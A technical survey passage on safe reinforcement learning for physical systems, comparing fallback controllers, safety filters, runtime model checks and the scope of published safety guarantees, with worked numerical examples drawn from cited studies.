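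Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving. The car again improved while staying within the constraint. These are strong results for learning on real hardware, although they come from one car on one small course. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from later switching and how much from a better learning policy.

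### An emergency stop in every state

MASE, an earlier algorithm, doesn't have to predict the cost of a rescue. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent has an emergency stop, which takes it from any state straight back to the start. The agent may choose an action only if

μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a) ≤ b,

where μ is the predicted cost of this one step, βσ is the bound on the prediction's error, and b is the most the step may cost. For a budget on a whole run, b is whatever remains of it. If no action passes the test, the agent makes an emergency stop before anything goes wrong.

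The agent then receives a penalty of −c/(βσ), where c is a constant and βσ is the smallest error bound among the actions in that state. With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if the error bound is 0.5 and −20 if it is 0.05. Early in training, many stops are false alarms caused by a lack of data, and a large penalty would teach the agent to avoid safe places. As the error bounds shrink, MASE recalculates the penalties it has recorded.

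If the error bounds are right, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent does not break the limit at any step. This is a stronger guarantee than SOOPER's limit on average cost. On two Safety Gym tasks, MASE kept within a budget of 20 in every episode, while three standard algorithms repeatedly exceeded it but earned higher final rewards. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the stops prevented the agent from exploring, because the error bounds were sometimes very conservative.

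This approach depends on having an emergency stop. A slow warehouse robot may have one, if a person can carry it back to its starting point, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second does not. Wendl and colleagues call the assumption restrictive because it in effect lets an agent stop time. Wachi and colleagues consider it natural where people can step in. They acknowledge that human help may be too expensive in hazardous places, and suggest that an agent there would have to learn to get back by itself. One of their motivating examples, planetary exploration, takes place in this kind of environment.

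### Switching when the risk estimate is unreliable

SOOPER adds predicted cost and uncertainty together, so a low predicted cost can compensate for high uncertainty. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, test them separately. Their safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty σ² of that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if

risk ≥ τ_risk or σ² ≥ τ_unc.

For a robot that inserts a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for estimated risk and 0.45 for σ². An action with an estimated risk of only 0.1 would therefore still trigger the recovery policy if σ² were 0.6.

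One neural network produces both estimates. It outputs a prediction and a measure of the evidence supporting that prediction, and σ² is inversely proportional to this measure. Producing both estimates took 2.6 milliseconds on the real task, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on larger shares of 200 recorded runs near a particular kind of failure, σ² fell, as it should.

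The recovery policy was trained on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from a near-failure. Each method then ran on a real robot arm for three sessions of three hours each. Unsafe events included pressing too hard and entering forbidden areas of the motherboard.

| Method | Success rate after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 71% | 56 |
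| Recovery policy with an ordinary risk critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, switching on risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, switching on risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The last two rows are the most informative because those two methods differ only in the rule for switching. Three sessions is a small sample, but the difference between them is much larger than the variation between sessions. In simulation, adding the uncertainty rule cut unsafe events by 34% on one task and 14% on another.

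The recovery policy returns control as soon as the learning policy proposes an acceptable action. This wastes less time than SOOPER's rule, but early in training the robot can switch back and forth between the two policies near a failure. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, since both the critic and the recovery policy learned from limited data. They say interventions fell during training because the learning policy improved. The critic learns from recorded data beforehand and the thresholds stay fixed, so SEVI shows the value of being strict where knowledge is poor but doesn't test loosening the rule as knowledge improves.

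### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The Dyna-style method of Eisele and colleagues, from April 2026, loosens its safety rule as it learns and needs no separate fallback. Its safety filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest permitted one. A second learned policy, the filter policy, determines which actions are permitted in each state by drawing a boundary through the set of possible actions.

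Suppose the only action is a motor setting between −1 and 1, and higher settings are safer in the current state. The filter policy chooses a strictness u between 0 and 1, and the filter permits settings of at least 2u − 1. With u = 0.1, it permits settings of −0.8 or higher. With u = 0.9, it permits only settings of 0.8 or higher, so if the learning policy proposes 0.5, the filter changes it to 0.8.

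The filter policy receives a reward of 1 for every safe step in the model and a large penalty for a failure, which includes leaving the area where the model is certain. It also receives a small penalty for strictness, so it learns to restrict actions only where necessary. After each round of real experience, the agent retrains the model, which is then certain about more situations, and trains a less restrictive filter.

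Eisele and colleagues ran ten trials on the cart with a pole and ten on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors. On both tasks, their agent had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three agents they compared it with, including PPO-Lagrangian, excluding failures in the initial data that each agent received. On the walker, their agent's reward matched PPO-Lagrangian's but was lower than that of a similar model-based agent without a filter. Its reward stopped rising, and the area where the model was certain grew less than for the cart. Eisele and colleagues conclude that difficulty expanding this area efficiently limits their method in systems with many variables.

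Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also correct actions, but their correction becomes weaker as uncertainty rises. Five networks predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over the next H steps. If an action would lower the predicted safety too much, the filter changes it by

shortfall × g / (‖g‖² + σ²/k).

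The shortfall is how far the action misses the filter's condition, and the vector g gives the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest. σ measures disagreement among the networks, and k is a constant set to 1,000. With σ = 0.3, the correction has almost its full strength where ‖g‖ = 1. It falls to about half strength where ‖g‖ = 0.01, meaning that the action hardly affects predicted safety.

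The filter acts less forcefully when its safety estimate is uncertain. One argument for this choice is that a violent correction based on a bad estimate may make a robot without a reliable fallback fall over. Uncertainty can also make the filter act sooner. The filter relies on the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions (two of the five networks), so disagreement among the networks lowers the safety estimate.

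In simulation, robots trained on flat ground faced pushes, noisy motors and uneven terrain. The filter kept them upright more often than a learned barrier function did, and robots without a filter did worst. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps the filter became too cautious, which reduced reward and sometimes even the success rate.

On flat ground, the critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for an existing fall predictor. It missed fewer falls (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). These rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 62% reported for both predictors. Ju and colleagues varied the horizon and the critic's inputs in their comparisons, so the results don't show whether weakening the correction helps. They have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

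### Pessimism only where the critic is unsure

Uncertainty can also influence how a safety critic is trained, before the agent uses the critic to judge actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate risk, but such a critic can raise its cost estimates almost everywhere. Its estimates for safe and dangerous actions then become more similar, so the policy gets little guidance on how to become safer.

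Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, concentrate the pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each recorded state and action, they calculate a score u, which estimates how strongly a small change in that record would alter the critic. The weight on pessimism is then

log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average.

A familiar, low-cost record with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1. An unfamiliar, high-cost one with u = 10 gets 4.8, about 50 times as much. After each update, the method also moves the critic's most uncertain estimates towards its estimates for similar records where uncertainty is low. This helps if costs change gradually, but it could hide a sudden hazard near familiar states.

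Each cell gives average reward, then average cost. The unconstrained agent has no safety critic.

| Task (χ) | Unconstrained agent | Uniformly pessimistic critic | *Safe But Not Sorry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goal, level 1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car, reach goal, level 2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car, press button, level 1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
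| Car, press button, level 2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm, reach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report that the new method cut safety violations by about 40%, citing a comparison with the unconstrained agent on the easier button task. The uniformly pessimistic critic had an even lower cost on that task. The new method had a lower cost than that critic on the other five tasks and a higher reward on four of the six, but many of the differences are small compared with the reported variation. If χ is the cost limit, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' notation, the new method exceeded that limit on four tasks.

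The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. On the harder goal task, Bethell and colleagues compared changes in each critic's predicted costs around hazards with changes in the true costs. The error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for the uniformly pessimistic one. However, the method has no fallback to take over if the critic is wrong about an action.

### When the fallback is slow or unsafe

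A fallback that is safe but bad at the task mainly slows learning. Wendl and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to reach a small goal. A hand-written fallback that only braked kept the robot within the constraint, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback trained to reach a larger goal. Most of the advantage may have come from the policy learning from the trained fallback. When the policy started from scratch, it did not master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. On a different task, SOOPER reached the same high performance from three starting policies with different degrees of caution.

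Some designs are meant to lose less reward while the fallback is in control. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner searches for the most rewarding way to recover, and uses the simple fallback only to check that every state on the way is recoverable. A robot that meets an obstacle can then steer around it instead of stopping. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts from a fallback that already reaches the goal, such as a stable robot-arm controller that wastes energy, and uses a learned policy to improve on it.

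An unsafe fallback is a much more serious problem. If SOOPER's model correctly predicts that the fallback will exceed the budget, the test fails at the first step and the agent hands control to the fallback, which then exceeds the budget. If the model underestimates the fallback's cost, the agent hands over too late. A cautious fallback leaves some room for error. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within its budget even though the fallback had trained without them.

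In a *SafeExplorer* (2026) experiment with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the recovery policy often failed. Two methods that relied on it had between 38,000 and 55,000 falls and earned little reward, much like an ordinary agent without a recovery policy. The learning policy kept entering dangerous states because it never learned to avoid them by itself, and the recovery policy kept failing to return the robot to safety.

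A fallback can also be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Hard braking may be the best response on an empty road but not with a lorry close behind. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore distinguishes a *backup policy*, which has been proven able to reach a known safe set, from a fallback policy in general, which is only a candidate. Its method simulates several candidates in parallel, because one may still be safe when another is not. The simulations cover a limited time, so they can't prove that the system will stay safe indefinitely.

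Engineers often have to supply the fallback themselves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes they have a simple linear controller and a set of states that it is known to keep safe. *RECREG* (2026) instead trains the backup policy alongside the task policy, and updates its estimate of which states are safe as both policies improve. This removes the need for an existing fallback, but the agent may take unsafe actions early in training, before the backup policy and the safety estimate become reliable.

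## Checking the model during operation and withdrawing freedom

Even where an agent's model is accurate today, it may be wrong next month because brakes wear, rain falls on a familiar road, or a delivery robot picks up a heavier parcel. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a slow drift of this kind, which could come from motors heating up or from changes in contact or stiffness. A controller with a fixed model followed its target poorly once the drift began. A controller with a fixed safety margin stayed within its constraints but remained overcautious.

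An agent that has relaxed its constraints is more exposed to such changes because it no longer has the margin that would have absorbed them. Its uncertainty estimate may not reveal them. With fixed hyperparameters, a Gaussian process lowers σ just as much after a reading that contradicts all the earlier ones as after one that confirms them, and the members of an ensemble trained on dry roads can still agree when the road is icy. The agent therefore needs a separate test that compares the model's predictions with what happens and withdraws freedom when the two no longer match.

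### A game against the disturbance

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues built such a test in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They start with a rough physical model and put everything it leaves out into an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state x. They then treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system within its limits while an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful disturbance that a bound D̂(x) allows in each state. The value of the game, V(x), is the closest the system will come to the limit if both sides play perfectly. The safe set is every state where V(x) is at least 0. Engineers call this method *reachability analysis*.

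For example, suppose a drone is falling at 3 metres per second, and full thrust would slow it by 5 metres per second squared without disturbance. A disturbance of up to 1.5 in either direction could reduce that deceleration to 3.5, so the worst-case stopping distance is 3² / (2 × 3.5), or 1.29 metres. At a height of 1.2 metres, V is −0.09, and the state is outside the safe set. If data narrow the disturbance bound to 0.5, the worst-case stopping distance falls to 1.0 metre, V rises to 0.2, and the same state is inside the safe set.

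The learning policy may take any action wherever V(x) is above 0. At the edge of the safe set, a safe controller takes over and picks the action that raises V fastest under the worst-case disturbance.

The bound comes from a Gaussian process, which estimates the disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured motion. For each state, D̂(x) is the range that contains the disturbance with probability p (95% in the experiments). As data accumulate, the range usually narrows and the safe set grows. However, computing a new safe set can take seconds or minutes, and the agent has to keep moving in the meantime.

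### Testing the bound between updates

Fisac and colleagues use the new measurements immediately to check the old bound. They update the Gaussian process after each measurement and compute

λ(x) = P( d(x) is in D̂(x), given all measurements so far ).

The learning policy keeps control only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, where λ₀ is a threshold below p. Otherwise the safe controller acts. Control returns to the learning policy once confidence recovers, for instance when the drone moves to a place where its measurements fit the model again.

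Suppose the agent expected a disturbance of 0 with σ = 0.5 when it computed its bound. The 95% bound is then −0.98 to 0.98. New measurements shift the expected disturbance, but σ stays at 0.5 for simplicity, as in the experiments.

| Disturbance the agent now expects | Confidence λ in the old bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

With λ₀ = 0.9, the safe controller takes over before the expected disturbance reaches 0.4, well inside the bound. With λ₀ = 0.5, it takes over only when the expected disturbance reaches the edge of the bound, where the actual disturbance is as likely to be outside as inside. A high threshold therefore leads to interventions over minor deviations, and a low one lets the disturbance leave the bound before the safe controller intervenes. Raising p widens the bound and shrinks the safe set, possibly until it is empty, while lowering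 p enlarges the safe set but makes later measurements more likely to cast doubt on it.

This test guarantees only that, with probability at least λ(x), V will not fall at the moment the safe controller takes over. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger test from the fact that the bound does not have to hold everywhere. The states with V = 0.5, for example, form a contour inside the safe set. If the bound holds everywhere on any one such contour between the agent and the edge of the set, the safe controller can keep the agent inside that contour forever. An agent that gives up control early still has more of these contours between it and the edge. But numerical methods could estimate the probability this stronger test needs for only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments used the local test.

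### The quadrotor and the fan

In the first of three experiments, a real quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained learning policy and immediately fell. The safe controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about a minute of such rescues, the drone could roughly follow a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The rescues slowed learning, because the drone's motion under the safe controller gave little information about the effects of the learning policy's commands.

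The second experiment added the learned bound and the test. The drone began with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared in every state, and after ten seconds of flight it computed a new bound and a much larger safe set. This set was too large, and the drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound. The test repeatedly kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a third safe set, between the first two in size, and the test stopped intervening. Nothing in the room had changed, so the test can also correct an agent that relaxed its constraints on too little evidence.

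In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2, and the researchers switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan stood on the ground and blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The drone had to work harder to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the test, the drone hit the ground several times. With the test, the safe controller took over as the drone came down into the airflow, and the drone avoided that region for the rest of the flight. The drone did not recompute its safe set during either flight, so the difference came from the test.

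This is direct evidence that a safe set can fail and that a simple check can prevent the resulting crash, though the comparison shows only one flight of each kind. The arrangement of the fan also helped, because the wind grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone met weaker wind first and could climb away. If the fan had come on at full strength when the drone was at its lowest point, the drone would have had no such warning.

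For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process. Old measurements then count for less, just as distant ones do, and σ rises again in places the agent has not visited recently. The agent loses some freedom there even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Keeping several models

An agent can also keep a list of models and cross out those that turn out to be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) does this with formal methods, which use computer-checked proofs to show that software meets its requirements. Each model on the list has equations for the environment, a control program, and a proof that the program is safe if the equations are right. At every step, the agent crosses out any model that is inconsistent with the last observation, then chooses among the actions proved safe under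 every remaining model.

For example, a controller heats a tank of liquid that must not exceed 80 °C. The tank may be full or half full. Full power heats a full tank by 4 degrees per minute and a half-full one by 8. The liquid is at 74 °C, so the controller may use at most 75% power for the next minute, which would bring a half-full tank to the limit.

The controller tries 25% power for a minute. The model of the full tank predicts 75 °C and the model of the half-full tank predicts 76 °C. The thermometer reads 75 °C, so the controller rules out the half-full model. It may now use full power, which will bring the tank to 79 °C. If both models were still possible, it could use at most 62.5%. Had it left the heater off, both models would have predicted 74 °C, and the reading could not have shown which one was right.

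A version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm therefore favours actions for which the models predict different results, as long as they are certified safe under every model. They prove that if one model on the list is accurate, the agent never breaks the safety limit and never removes that model from the list. If every state also has a safe action that distinguishes a false model from the accurate one, the agent eventually removes the false one.

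In tests, the algorithm controlled a simulated car that had to keep its distance from the car in front. An unknown factor that changed between episodes altered how the car responded to commands. The agent had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. It had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method and earned substantially more reward.

This depends on the accurate model being on the list and staying accurate. Suppose somebody now drains half the tank. The right model is now the one the controller has already removed. Full power heats the liquid from 75 to 83 °C, which forces the controller to remove its last model too. The published algorithm allows an action if every remaining model certifies it, so it allows any action when the list is empty. The proof excludes this case by assumption, but a real system would need a rule that switches to a fallback.

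Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of models at certain known moments. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian, and all its models were restored before the pedestrian task. This works when the agent knows that its situation has changed, but it does not know when a slow leak starts or a brake wears down.

### Letting the constraint tighten again

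*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach further by replacing the list of models with bounds on unknown quantities. One of its examples is a train that must stop before a certain point, although its exact response to braking is unknown. Each measurement can only tighten the bounds, and the proof requires that new knowledge never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This is sensible for a quantity that never changes, but if the brakes wear, the old bound is wrong and the shield cannot widen it.

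They treat an unknown slope differently, widening the bound as the train moves away from the last measurement, even if no prediction error has been observed. If the slope adds at most 0.1 metres per second squared at one point, and its effect can change by 0.001 per metre of track, the train must allow for 0.3 after another 200 metres unless it takes a new measurement. A bound on braking could widen over time in the same way if engineers knew how fast a brake can wear.

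*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) allows a discarded model to return. Its safety filter scores each model by its squared prediction errors over the last W steps and keeps every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best. The next action must satisfy a barrier condition under all the models it keeps. The filter keeps only the best model when η is zero and every model at all times when η is very large.

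In the tank example, a test at 25% power gives the wrong model an error of 1 degree and the right one no error. Let W be 10 tests. Just before somebody drains the tank, the full model has a score of 0 and the half-full model a score of 10. After n further tests, the scores are n and 10 − n. The half-full model returns after five tests if η = 0 and after three if η = 4. But the larger tolerance also slows the original relaxation, because a controller that starts with no data needs five tests to discard the wrong model instead of one.

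In simulations with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, a quadrotor with this filter stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting point. The rival methods, some adaptive and some built for a fixed worst case, succeeded in 0 to 88% of runs. The filter could check up to 250,000 models within the control loop. It also adapted to wind and a dropped load on a small real drone, and to changing tyre grip on a model race car. The safety proof requires the filter to always keep at least one model that is no more optimistic than the truth. The controller cannot determine the tolerance η needed for this, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose it by experiment.

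### Hidden friction, mass and gravity

A fixed list has to include something close to the real conditions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, instead let the agent construct a model for conditions it has not met before. They train a set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k in advance and predict the next state as

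b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

When friction or mass changes, the agent only has to refit the numbers b₁ to b_k to its latest observations, which is a small calculation that requires no retraining.

Near an obstacle, the shield draws several actions from the policy and gives each one a score:

score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ.

Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the robot must keep. Γ is a bound on the model's prediction error, and the shield sets it from recent errors by adaptive conformal prediction. L limits how fast clearance can change between states. The factor of 2 covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. With L = 1 and a predicted clearance of 0.12, an action passes if Γ is 0.04, because its score is 0.12 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.04. If worse recent predictions have raised Γ to 0.08, the score is −0.04 and the shield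 rejects the same action. The shield chooses at random from the best actions that pass, or takes the highest-scoring action if none do.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the average share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that an error exceeds Γ, and ε allows for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. They set δ to 2%. If ε were 5%, the bound would be 6.9%, or 69 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Even with ε = 0 it would permit 20, so it is much weaker than a promise never to break the limit.

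In simulation, robots were trained with gravity, mass, friction and other settings between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with more obstacles and with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield worked best with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions, and this combination consistently had a low violation rate and a high reward. Six other algorithms did worse overall, even though they received the true values of the hidden settings. The full method added 5% to 45% to an episode's running time.

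The settings changed only between episodes, so these experiments do not show how the shield handles a change during an episode. The shield also applies no conformal bound during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors and the least data about the robot's new conditions is available. Kwon and colleagues warn that the filter may also fail if the networks' training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

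### Thresholds for changing traffic

Two driving studies from 2026 tighten a threshold when conditions change, but neither measures the uncertainty of a learned dynamics model. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the threshold for a single step is

(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g,

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. With a budget of 6 left for 60 steps, the threshold is 0.1 on an open road and 0.05 in traffic where g is 0.5. The cost it applies to depends on how close other vehicles are. The paper acknowledges that density and its rate of change are simple proxies for a learned measure of uncertainty. A car whose brakes had failed on an empty road would keep its loose threshold.

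The shield cut the average collision rate on four simulated tasks from 8.2% to 0.7%. The averages for each level of change are less uniform:

| Change in traffic | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% |
| Medium | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| Strong | 8.2% | 1.0% |

With the shield, collisions were nearly seven times as common under strong change as under no change, while the rate without it hardly rose. The shield helped throughout but was less effective in the conditions it was designed for. The experiments did not include a shield with a fixed threshold, so the benefit may come from having a shield at all rather than from adjusting it. The figures also need some caution because, on the merging task, the unshielded agent's reported spreads are identical for collision rate, proximity risk and distance, which suggests a copying error.

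*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tries to act before the change arrives. A network summarises recent traffic as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two is the expected change, A. From past runs, the method estimates C, the largest change after which the agent usually became safe again quickly enough. The threshold is then

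τ = τ₀ − λ · max(0, A/C − 1).

The weight λ sets how strongly the threshold tightens. With τ₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2, C = 2 and A = 3, the threshold falls to 0.4. The learned forecast estimates how much the traffic will change, not how wrong the agent's predictions are, so an agent with an excellent model of both kinds of traffic would still face a tighter threshold.

The experiment compared four agents on a merging task. One used the forecast to adjust its training, another used it to tighten a shield, and a third did both.

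| Agent | Violations in the first 1,000 steps after a change | Violations 3,000–5,000 steps after | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Training only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

All three versions reduced violations, but there is only weak evidence that they help specifically after a change. The traffic changed on about half of all steps, so each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of other changes. The ordinary agent was no less safe just after a change than thousands of steps later. The paper also does not analyse how much the extra safety reduced task performance.

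### How far an agent can go wrong before the test fires

Even a perfect test needs time to collect evidence. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions per second, each with a bound that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. An agent could withdraw its freedom after a single miss, or wait for three in a row. If misses are independent, the average time until the alarm is:

| Share of predictions that miss | Alarm after one miss | Alarm after three in a row |
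|---|---|---|
| 5% (the model is right) | 0.4 s | 168 s |
| 10% | 0.2 s | 22 s |
| 50% | 0.04 s | 0.28 s |
| 100% | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |

Reacting to every miss would cause more than two false alarms per second, so the agent would hardly ever be free. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces false alarms to about one every three minutes and still detects a drastic change almost at once. But it takes 22 seconds on average to detect a drift that has doubled the share of misses, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 220 metres in that time.

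The delay matters most when little margin is left. The car in the earlier braking example had cut its margin to 0.8 metres on its familiar stretch of road. It covers that distance in 0.08 seconds, which is time for four predictions. An agent with a slower test should keep a larger margin, even where its model has always been accurate.

Fisac and colleagues derive how long a bound that is correct now will remain correct as the agent moves:

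time = distance of the disturbance from the edge of its bound / (how sharply the disturbance and the bound can change between states × how fast the state can change).

If the distance is 0.3, the combined rate of change between neighbouring states is 1, and the state moves 3 units per second, the agent has a tenth of a second to react. This calculation applies to a disturbance that differs from place to place, but not to a fan that somebody switches on, because the fan changes the disturbance while the agent is in the same state.

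Some changes produce no evidence until it is too late. A car driving at a steady speed over a newly wet patch collects little information about its grip because it is not braking, so all its predictions may be correct until it needs to stop. Leaving the heater off creates the same problem, which is a reason for occasional safe experiments even after the agent has settled on a model.

After the alarm, the agent also needs a safe set that fits the new conditions. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) warns that recomputing a shield from scratch could cause fatal delays, so it prepares in advance for every safety requirement the agent might meet. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai avoid the full computation by training one safe policy for many possible masses and loads. During operation, they simulate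 that policy from the current state under the values that still seem plausible. If the policy avoids every obstacle in these simulations, the agent may act freely. The method worked for a simulated quadrotor with eight state variables, whereas exact reachability is impractical beyond about five.

A false alarm usually only reduces reward somewhat, as long as the safe controller is safe. However, Fisac and colleagues' safe controller relies on the same disturbance bound that is in doubt when the test fires. If the test fires at λ = 0.5, the guarantee that the controller's action will not make matters worse is also only 50%. A higher threshold λ₀ causes more interruptions, but the safe controller then takes over while there is still good reason to trust it.

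## What the safety guarantees cover and where they fail

Most of the methods described so far come with a proof of safety, but the guarantees and their conditions differ. In the table, δ is the accepted chance that the model's error bounds are wrong, and the last column describes the version the researchers actually ran.

| Method | What the proof assumes | What it guarantees | Does the tested version keep the proof? |
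|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safe starting states, known dynamics, known smoothness constants | Safety at every step, with probability 1 − δ | No: error bounds about 120 times narrower than the proof could require |
| Lyapunov regions (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Safe starting policy, known smoothness constants, calibrated model | Safety at every step, with probability 1 − δ | No: smaller error multiplier β |
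| Safe equilibrium exploration | Known Lipschitz constant, true next state always among those predicted | Safety at every step, with no allowance for failure | Yes, on small grids |
| SafeMPC | Small safe set with a known controller, known smoothness constants, calibrated model | Safety at every step, with probability 1 − δ | No: smaller β |
| SageDynX | Safe starting set, known maximum noise and complexity bound, but no resets | Safety at every step, with probability 1 − δ | No: 15 to 50 sampled models, without the extra margin |
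| Conservative and Adaptive Penalty | Finitely many states and actions, penalty large enough to cover the model's error | Expected cost within budget for every policy used, with probability 1 − δ | No: tuned penalty |
| ActSafe | Safe starting policy, known smoothness constants, calibrated model, a reset after each episode | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with probability 1 − δ | No: tuned penalty and neural networks |
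| SOOPER | As for ActSafe, plus a fallback that meets the budget under every plausible model | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with probability 1 − δ | No: neural networks in place of a provably calibrated model |
| Adaptive shield (Kwon and colleagues) | Limit on how fast clearance changes, bounds that hold at the stated rate | Limit on the average share of unsafe steps | Partly: no conformal bound for the first 100 steps of an episode |

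SPOWL is not in the table because it may violate its constraints early in training. Among the methods in the table, only safe equilibrium exploration was implemented in a form that its proof fully covers. Most of the other proofs use constants that were too conservative for practical use.

The safety evidence for the tested versions therefore comes mostly from experiments, and a few clean runs can't rule out frequent violations. SageDynX had no violations in ten runs on each of two tasks. If the runs are independent, ten clean runs on a task are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 26% of runs. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.3%.

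Sometimes a proof covers one part of a system but not the part that makes the decision. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) presents a safety filter for a robot arm that sweeps objects across a table. A user gives the filter a picture of an outcome to avoid, and a network scores how closely the current situation resembles it. Conformal prediction sets a threshold on this score that catches at least a chosen share of real failures.

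However, the filter has to act before a failure, so it applies the same threshold to another network, which predicts how close the robot will later come to the outcome in the picture. The guarantee does not cover that prediction, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Calibrating the network directly would require labels for which states are truly unsafe, so they assume that its errors are small.

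### What small probabilities and averages allow

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.63,

or about 63%. An agent that takes 50 steps per second gets there in 200 seconds. To keep the chance of failure over those 10,000 steps to 1%, it would need a failure rate of about one in a million per step.

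The guarantees in the table that hold "with probability 1 − δ" are stronger than this, because δ covers all of training. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of training runs may break the guarantee, however long they last. If a company trained 1,000 robots separately, the guarantee would allow an average of 50 such runs. The proofs don't cover what happens in those runs, where the error bounds may be wrong in many states at once.

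Safety-critical systems often need much lower failure rates. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the requirement at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation and writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. At 50 steps per second, this is one failure in 18 trillion steps. Calibrating conformal bounds to miss no more often than that would require about 18 trillion past prediction errors, which one robot would take more than 11,000 years to collect. A fleet of 10,000 robots could collect them in just over a year, but only if neither the environment nor the policy changed in the meantime.

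An expected-cost budget allows rare disasters for a different reason. A harm with a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 0.001 adds only 1 to the expected cost. With a budget of 25, as in several of the experiments above, an agent could cause this harm in one of every 40 episodes and still satisfy the constraint if it incurred no other cost.

Testing can also easily miss such a harm. An event with a probability of 0.001 per run has only a 12% chance of occurring in the 128 runs averaged for each of SOOPER's reported costs, so the average would usually not include it.

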